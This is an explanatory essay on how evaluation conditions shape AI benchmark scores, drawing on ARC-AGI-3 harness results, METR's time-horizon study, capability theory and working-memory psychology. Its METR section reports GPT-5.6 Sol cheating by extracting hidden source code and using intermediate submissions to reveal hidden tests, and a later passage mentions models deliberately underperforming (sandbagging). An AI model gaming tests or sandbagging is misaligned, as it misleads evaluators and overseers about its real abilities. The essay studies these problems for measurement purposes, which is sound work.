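OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a large difference. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses on non-public games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

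| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, the score was 98.6% at maximum effort and peaked at 99.9% at a lower setting. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. One possible reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again before each action, so it benefits more from extra thinking. OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reworking the game in this way. This would not explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

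The Provider Adapter works somewhat like a memory aid. Someone who forgot her reasoning after every move of a long puzzle, and had only a few notes to go on, would probably do much better if she could keep all her working, even though she was no cleverer. The comparison is limited because a person who loses her notes still has her memory, whereas a model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the software sends it back. Astra has no score "without aids" to compare with these two scores.

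ARC Prize plans to report both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same simple interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The same interface may not be equally fair to every model, though. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may put them at a disadvantage against models trained differently.

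Comparing models' scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely reported comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. The models therefore differed by about 55 percentage points on the same harness, and the other 37 points of the reported gap came from running Astra on a different one.

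ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

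### Passing a test by breaking its rules

Scores are even harder to interpret when a model cheats. In June 2026, the research group METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that a time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

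METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Its estimate for the model depended heavily on how it counted the runs that involved cheating.

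| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. Either of these higher rates puts the time horizon above 20 hours.

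Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual method, measures how often the model produces a legitimate solution when it can choose its own approach. This underestimates its ability if it cheats on tasks it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, so skill at finding bugs raises its software development score. Discarding runs with cheating works only if the remaining tasks are representative, which they won't be if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck. In this evaluation, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

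METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) METR also thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a tester could change the estimated time horizon by rewriting the instructions, without changing the model.

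### What it takes to have a capability

These cases raise the question of which score, if any, shows what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add two numbers, even without a wish or an intention, if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at adding them.

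They suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do the task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt had also told the model to answer 57 to everything, it would still say 57 after the change to 24, so its original answer would not count as addition. The tester discards outputs that fail this test and checks how often the rest are correct. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably in at least one set of background conditions, which include the prompt and usually the harness.

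On this account, Qwen's failures on 2-back are not evidence that it lacks the memory for the task, because it was doing 1-back. Astra's scores in the Standard harness do not count against its ability to play the games, since it succeeds reliably in the Provider Adapter. Wrong answers from a model that underperforms deliberately are not evidence of inability either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes such underperformance from ordinary failure because the model has the ability but suppresses it during the test.

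It is hard to know what to conclude about a model that never tries. If Qwen never attempts the 2-back task, the tester has to discard all its answers, and the claim that Qwen succeeds whenever it tries becomes trivially true. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Their caution avoids crediting Qwen with an ability it has never shown, but it may be too generous. Qwen still could not do the task after instructions, a demonstration and ten rounds of practice with feedback, and being unable to take up a task is also a limitation.

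Discarding the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since in those runs the model was trying to pass the tests, not solve the tasks. But it left METR with a very wide interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours. And if models stop trying mainly on the tasks they find hardest, discarding those runs will make them look more capable than they are, because their success rate will be based on the easier tasks that remain.

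The account may also credit models with abilities too easily, because one favourable set of conditions is enough. Almost any model could add large numbers if its harness sent every sum to a calculator, and the answers would pass the behavioural test. Harding and Sharadin accept that very complex surrounding software can amount to a new model. They regard the boundary between model and software as largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting whatever stays fixed across all of a model's evaluations as part of the model. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning seems closer to letting it use its own abilities than giving it a calculator does, but that distinction would not settle every case. Astra, for example, wrote its own maze-solving programs but needed PRO-LONG to run them.

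For many purposes, the boundary matters less than the conditions in which people will use the model. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular deployment. A model with a perfect filter on its output might be able to write malicious code in general but not in the product people use. Similarly, a company that plans to use Astra in software that discards its reasoning should pay more attention to the 62.7%.

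They admit that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same output in every condition. It can also be hard to tell how much a tester must reword a question before a model can no longer answer it from memory. In such cases, researchers may need to examine the model's internal processes, as Gong did with n-back.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against underestimating models by assuming that failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability it is supposed to measure. The cause may be an *auxiliary factor*, something that lowers performance but is not part of that ability. A language model may fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps, just as a student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it with pen and paper.

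The form of the question can be an auxiliary factor too. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar: asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, and checking which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, apparently because it did not require the model to judge grammar explicitly.

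A model may contain a general method that another process disrupts. In experiments, small networks trained on a form of addition learned a procedure that worked for new sums, but memorised answers kept interfering with it for a while. Like defenders of benchmarks, Millière and Rathkopf accept a method that differs from people's, provided it works on new cases.

Almost any failure could be blamed on an auxiliary factor, so Millière and Rathkopf propose that a factor counts as auxiliary only if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. This rule is easy to apply when a model runs out of room to write its answer. It is harder to apply to n-back, where the interference comes from the other letters in the list. Someone who thinks of working memory as storage could call the interference auxiliary, but many psychologists consider resistance to interference part of working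 memory.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model should not have to resemble people to count as having an ability. They are responding to another objection, that human thought should be the standard for models because it is the only undisputed example we have of thinking with language. They agree that researchers have to begin with human abilities, but researchers who compare people with models need to apply the same standard to both. In one case they describe, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

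Researchers may also overlook human mistakes while counting those of models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that if accidental obstacles interfere with a model's use of its grammatical knowledge, it might be reasonable to discount some of its errors, as linguists do for human speakers. If the gap between what people know and what they do is smaller than linguists usually assume, researchers should instead count both human and model errors, in properly matched conditions.

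## Ways to separate strategy from capacity

Psychologists use four main methods to find out how much of a difference in scores comes from strategy. They restrict the strategies people can use, give everyone the same strategy, observe how people reach their answers, or look for patterns across several tests. AI researchers have a version of each method.

### Restricting strategies

One way to limit strategy is to leave participants no time for it. In a computer-paced span task, each sum or sentence stays on the screen for a fixed time, then the next item appears even if the participant isn't ready. If one person still outscores another, the difference is unlikely to come from extra time for rehearsal or imagery.

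Bailey tested the effect of pacing in 2012 by giving 125 students two versions each of operation span and reading span. In one version, a computer allowed four seconds for each sum or sentence and one second for each word. In the other, an experimenter moved the task on as soon as the student had answered. Friedman and Miyake had found that reading span predicted comprehension better when students could not set their own pace and so had no spare time. Bailey found no further gain from replacing the experimenter with a computer. Reading span correlated .33 with fluid intelligence when the experimenter set the pace and .32 when the computer did. For operation span, the correlations were .29 and .30.

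The versions still ranked people differently. Bailey spread the tasks over two sessions a week apart, which makes it possible to compare the effects of pacing, content and day.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Operation span and reading span, both experimenter-paced, a week apart | .60 |
| Operation span and reading span, both computer-paced, a week apart | .72 |
| Operation span and reading span, paced differently, same day | .37 in each session |
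| The two versions of operation span, a week apart | .53 |
| The two versions of reading span, a week apart | .34 |

Tasks with the same pacing agreed better than tasks with the same content. Strategy could explain this if students used the looser pacing to rehearse. They did take longer over sentences with the experimenter, 5.1 seconds on average, but the extra time was unrelated to fluid intelligence (−.01) and only weakly related to recall (.11). Bailey suggests that some students may have been anxious with an experimenter beside them. The versions also differed in more than pacing. Students read aloud in one and silently in the other, and in the silent version they more often recalled a word from a sentence instead of the word they were meant to remember.

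A fixed limit also gives some people more spare time than others. If the limit is four seconds, someone who solves a sum in two has two seconds left to rehearse, while someone who needs all four has none. Unsworth and colleagues (2005) therefore set each person's limit at their average time in practice plus 2.5 standard deviations. Personal limits don't equalise spare time either. A person who averages 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4 gets 3 seconds, which leaves one second to spare on an average sum. A slower person who averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8 gets 5 seconds, which leaves two.

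A span task with a strict time limit seems to measure more than speed. Among adults aged 18 to 80, scores from a task with a fast, fixed pace still predicted memory and fluid intelligence after controlling for general processing speed, whereas scores from an experimenter-paced version did not.

Lists of unpredictable length make it harder to plan ahead. In running span, letters appear one at a time, the list stops without warning, and the participant reports the last few. *Measuring Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Attention Control* (Burgoyne, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes research by Broadway and Engle (2010), who varied the speed of the letters and whether people knew in advance how many to report. People recalled more when letters appeared every two seconds rather than every half second, but neither speed nor advance knowledge made much difference to how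 scores correlated with complex span or fluid intelligence. One explanation is that people wait for the list to end because they can't tell which letters will count. The correlations would also stay the same if slower letters let everyone rehearse and raised every score by the same amount, since the ranking wouldn't change.

Psychologists can also block rehearsal directly by having people say something irrelevant. In *Recalling visual serial order for verbal sequences*, participants repeated "1, 2, 3" aloud, at about three digits a second, from the start of each trial until they finished recalling the list. The experimenter cautioned anyone who slowed down. In *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, 20 students who kept saying "ba-bi-bou" had an average span of four letters, well below the average in an earlier experiment without the syllables.

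The drop measures more than rehearsal. The syllables may interfere with the remembered items, as Souza and Oberauer argue, and saying them takes some attention. *Two Systems of Maintenance in Verbal Working Memory* describes a design that varies speech and attention separately. Participants either stay silent or repeat "oui", a short, common word that takes little attention to say. They also judge whether a square is at the top or bottom of the screen, a task that is made more or less demanding of attention. If saying "oui" lowers recall by the same amount at both levels of demand, its effect probably does not come from using up attention.

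Blocking speech also leaves people free to picture the items, or to keep one in memory by briefly turning their attention back to it, which psychologists call *refreshing*. *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?* raises the possibility that Chinese speakers, who often have long practice in rote learning, use rehearsal and refreshing together. If so, blocking only rehearsal would leave them with a strategy that others may not use.

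Clinicians usually give span tests without any of these controls. *Strategy Use on Clinical Administrations of Short-Term and Working Memory Tasks* (2020) reports an experiment that added them to forward and backward recall of digits, drawings of common objects and nonsense symbols. Participants either spoke, to limit rehearsal, or tapped, to limit refreshing. They always did best with digits and worst with symbols, and speaking and tapping disrupted backward recall equally. The clinical tests therefore seem to depend on rehearsal and on knowledge of words, so a low score could reflect a problem with language or with attention. The equal disruption may mean that rehearsal and refreshing matter equally, or that any second task would disrupt recall to the same degree.

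A second task can also add a new source of variation, because some people are better at doing two things at once. In the three-part model of a score, strategy had a variance of 0.3. If the second task removes all of that variance but adds 0.1 from dual-task skill, the score's correlation with capacity rises from 0.71 to 0.79. If it adds 0.3, the correlation stays at 0.71.

For AI systems, testers can remove the answer options, switch off tools or require an answer without written working. If one model outscores another only when both can write out their working, its lead probably came from the working. The software has to enforce these limits because a model may ignore an instruction, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it used forbidden methods in METR's tests. A restriction can also keep a model from using an ability it has, such as when it must do a long sum without writing out the steps.

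### The same method or the best support

A tester can teach everyone the same strategy instead of blocking strategies. If a gap then closes, the lower scorers had the capacity to do better and lacked only the method. MacLeod's colleagues used brief instructions to change how most students checked sentences against pictures, and Cokely and colleagues removed a difference between high-span and low-span students by teaching them all to tell stories.

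A gap that remains is harder to interpret. Some people may not have used the method, as happened with the visual strategy in Forsberg and colleagues' experiment. Others may need more practice, or the method may not suit them. Cokely and colleagues checked that everyone used the method by having students tell their stories aloud, but such a check deals only with the first problem.

A tester who wants to know each person's limit can instead let people use whatever strategy works best for them, with coaching and practice until their scores stop rising. This avoids penalising people whom the standard method doesn't suit. But it is slow, and a person's highest score so far may not be their limit. Chase and Ericsson's student needed hundreds of hours of practice to reach his best digit span.

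AI testers face the same choice between a common harness and *best-effort elicitation*, which means trying different prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance from each system. Suppose system A scores 60% in a common harness and 85% after a week of tuning, while system B scores 70% and 80%, so that tuning reverses their ranking. A company that plans to use a model without much adjustment should compare the common-harness scores. A tester checking whether a system could do something dangerous should look at the tuned scores, because users may find settings that the common harness does not include.

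The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025, ran thousands of models in the same test harness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that, for one set of multiple-choice tests, the harness took the option letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model therefore couldn't lose a point by failing to answer or gain one by working through the problem in writing first. The conditions were the same for every model, but they suited models that answer well immediately. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much difference the choice of test conditions can make.

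Optional tools cause a similar problem. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator because they didn't want this school mathematics benchmark to test arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend building such a tool into the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on whether the tester provided it. Alternatively, a model could answer with an expression such as 17 × 24, which the scoring software would then calculate.

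Best-effort elicitation can prove that a system can do something, but a failure shows only that the testers did not find a way to get it to. Bean and colleagues describe work by Phuong and colleagues, who ran models repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce. The models could do the tasks, but a single run would probably have missed this.

Taking the best of many attempts can also make luck look like ability. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.75^10). Choosing the best prompt has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose 20 prompts all produce a true accuracy of 60%, and a tester tries each on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 69% on average. The tester should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions and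 report its score on another.

### Observing how answers come about

People's reports are the easiest evidence of strategy to collect, but people may not notice what they do, or may report rehearsing only the lists they remember well. Recording behaviour as it happens avoids some of these problems. Souza and Oberauer had people rehearse aloud so they could count the words spoken in each gap and sort them into patterns. Participants said about 11 words per list at a medium pace and 19 at a slow one. These counts don't rely on people remembering what they did, but they miss silent rehearsal and mental images, and telling people to speak may change what they do.

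Response times and eye movements can reveal people's strategies without requiring them to describe what they did. Students who formed a mental image of a sentence before seeing the picture took longer over the sentence and then answered faster. In a matrix test, someone who works out the answer first should look mostly at the matrix before turning to the options, while someone who eliminates options should look back and forth. Raden and Jarosz used such records to show that people's strategies were consistent across two tests. However, eye movements show only where a person looked. Someone might construct an answer and then check it against every option, which would look much like elimination.

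A language model's written reasoning provides a more detailed record, if it reflects how the model reached the answer. In experiments by Beger and colleagues, the rules that models stated usually fitted the grids they drew, but this does not prove that the models used those rules.

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, a tester has to change the question or the reasoning and see how the answer responds. The tester can add a hint to a question, such as a note saying that the answer is C. If the model often switches to C but never mentions the note, its written reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. The tester can also alter a step in the reasoning, say from "17 × 20 = 340" to "17 × 20 = 350", and let the model continue. If the final answer changes by 10, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected the mistake, or it may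 have reached the answer without the written step. A model can pass the second test and fail the first, because its answer can depend both on a written step and on something the reasoning leaves out.

A model's internal activity is useful when the written record is missing or doubtful, but finding information there does not show that the model uses it. Researchers get better evidence by changing the activity and observing the effect on the model's answers, as Gong did with the n-back task.

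### What several tests have in common

Every test requires abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Operation span requires some arithmetic, for example, and reading span requires reading. Psychologists try to separate out what the tests share by estimating a *common factor*, an unobserved variable that accounts for the correlations between them. In the simplest version,

score on test *i* = *lᵢ* × common factor + everything specific to test *i*

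where *lᵢ*, the loading, shows how strongly the test reflects the factor. With scores and factor on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests give one correlation, which is not enough to find two loadings. With three tests, the loadings follow from the correlations:

*l₁*² = *r₁₂* × *r₁₃* / *r₂₃*

If the first of three tests correlates .56 with the second and .48 with the third, and the second and third correlate .42, the first test's loading on their common factor is √(.56 × .48 / .42), or .80. Burgoyne and colleagues recommend at least three tasks for each ability and about 250 people or more. They point out that the common factor excludes unwanted processes only if the tasks do not share them.

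Strategy may be one of the things the tasks share. Suppose that spans for digits, letters and words depend on three uncorrelated capacities. On each test, the relevant capacity contributes 0.5 of the variance, error contributes 0.2, and a habit of grouping items, which helps equally on all three tests, contributes the remaining 0.3. Every pair of tests then correlates .30, and each test has a loading of √.30, or .55, on a common factor. A researcher might call this factor memory capacity, although it consists entirely of the habit of grouping. Testing more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the mistake.

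Adding tests on which the habit is useless could expose the mistake. If span for unfamiliar symbols, which are hard to group, were unrelated to the other tests, the factor could not be a general memory capacity. Bailey's results illustrate how the choice of tests can shape a factor. Two factors, one for experimenter-paced tasks and one for computer-paced tasks, fitted the four sets of scores much better than a single working-memory factor. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which complex span and n-back correlated only .20, though psychologists use both to measure working memory.

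A factor can still be more informative than a single test. Burgoyne and colleagues describe an analysis by Engle and colleagues (1999) in which factors for complex and simple span correlated .68, but only the complex span factor predicted fluid intelligence when both were in the model. Burgoyne and colleagues take this as evidence that controlling attention matters more for reasoning than storage does. A shared strategy could in principle produce the same pattern. Elaboration is unlikely to be that strategy, because controlling for it did not weaken the link between complex span and fluid intelligence in Bailey and colleagues' experiments.

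AI researchers can treat each model as a test-taker. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between sets was .64. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so a common factor might mostly measure size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

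Kearns proposed a *structured capabilities model*, in which a model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. Scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, since they cannot go below the level of guessing or above 100%, and each set of questions has its own error. Fitting this model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was most closely related to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third to reasoning over several steps.

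Kearns concludes that accounting for size removes a misleading general factor, but the S-shaped curve seems to have broken up that factor instead. A version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). All three factors in the structured model also remained correlated with size.

To test the model's predictions, Kearns left out one set of questions at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to estimate how those capabilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error on a transformed scale, so the figures are not percentage points.

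| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Earlier method that extracts capabilities without allowing for measurement error | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model clearly did better than size alone. It also beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Much of that difference came from one set, on sequences of events. Without that set, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

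The separate error terms can absorb a quirk of one set of questions, such as confusing wording, but not a strategy that helps on every set. All the sets were multiple choice and ran in the same harness, so a habit of ruling out implausible options could become part of a factor. Kearns acknowledges that the common format limits the findings and that the analysis cannot establish what caused the scores. Researchers would need to include tests with written answers to find out whether a factor reflects such a habit.

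### What benchmark developers check

Benchmark developers could build in many of these checks, but Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles suggests that they often don't. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases, the ability being measured combined several smaller ones, so two systems could reach the same total with different strengths. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew their questions only from data that was easy to obtain.

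Questions with convenient numbers can favour a particular strategy. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on them and still fail on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the questions, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the score measures the ability. Measuring only the intended ability and analysing errors are the most useful for separating strategy from capacity. If a reasoning test also requires knowledge of geography, the developer can test that knowledge separately and avoid counting missing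 facts as bad reasoning. An error analysis can then show whether the remaining failures have more to do with, say, long instructions than with difficult reasoning.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, whose developers said that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They would label how much of each skill every problem requires. They consider the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but less clearly valid for logical reasoning in general. Their recommendations are sensible, but they measured how common various practices are, not whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict performance better. Testing this would require a comparison like the one between different versions of reading span.

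### A plan for a ten-point gap

Suppose system A scores 80% on a recall benchmark and system B scores 70%. In each of the 500 items, the system reads 60 lines such as "Dr Osei is in room 214" and must pick one person's room from four options. The systems may write before they answer. In the logs, A usually copies out the relevant line first, while B answers immediately.

The tester should first check that the gap is larger than chance would produce. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, its standard error is

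√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 2.7 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points. With only 100 items, it would run from about −2 to 22, and there might be no gap to explain. A real gap could come from either strategy or capacity, and the tester can look for the results in this table.

| Check | Points to strategy | Points to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Use new names and numbers, and take the wrong options from the same list | The gap shrinks, because A had been using recall from training or clues in the options | The gap stays near ten points |
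| Make both systems answer immediately | A loses more than B, and the gap shrinks | The gap stays about the same |
| Make both systems copy out the relevant line first | B rises to about A's level | B stays about ten points behind |
| Find the best prompt for each on separate items, with equal effort | B catches up with a different prompt | B stays behind with every prompt |
| Change the room number in the line A has copied | A gives the changed number, so it relies on the copy | A gives the original number, so copying may not explain its lead |
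| Vary the list from 10 lines to 240 | B trails by about the same amount even on very short lists | Both do well on short lists, but B starts to fail at a shorter length |
| Add recall tests on which copying does not help | A leads only on the original kind of test | A leads on the new tests too |

None of these results is decisive alone. If both systems fall to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they must answer immediately, the gap will vanish whatever caused it. The gap can also vanish if both systems score near 100%. B may also fail to copy the right line, so the tester has to read its output before concluding that copying did not help.

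Suppose the checks give these results:

| Condition | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New names and numbers, wrong options from the same list | 79% | 70% | 9 points |
| Both answer immediately | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
| Both copy out the line first | 81% | 79% | 2 points |

The second row makes clues in the options and recall from training unlikely explanations. The last two rows suggest that A's lead came mainly from copying. The gap fell by eight points, with a margin of error of about seven, so the tester should repeat the comparison with more items before relying on it. If A had scored 66% and 82% in the last two conditions and B had scored 55% and 71%, the gap would have stayed at 11 points and capacity would be the better explanation.

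The tester might also find that the systems perform equally on 60 lines when both copy, but that A gets 70% and B 50% on 240 lines. In that case, strategy explains most of the published gap, but A also has the larger capacity. Someone searching short lists could use B with an instruction to copy the line first, though A would still be the better choice for long lists.
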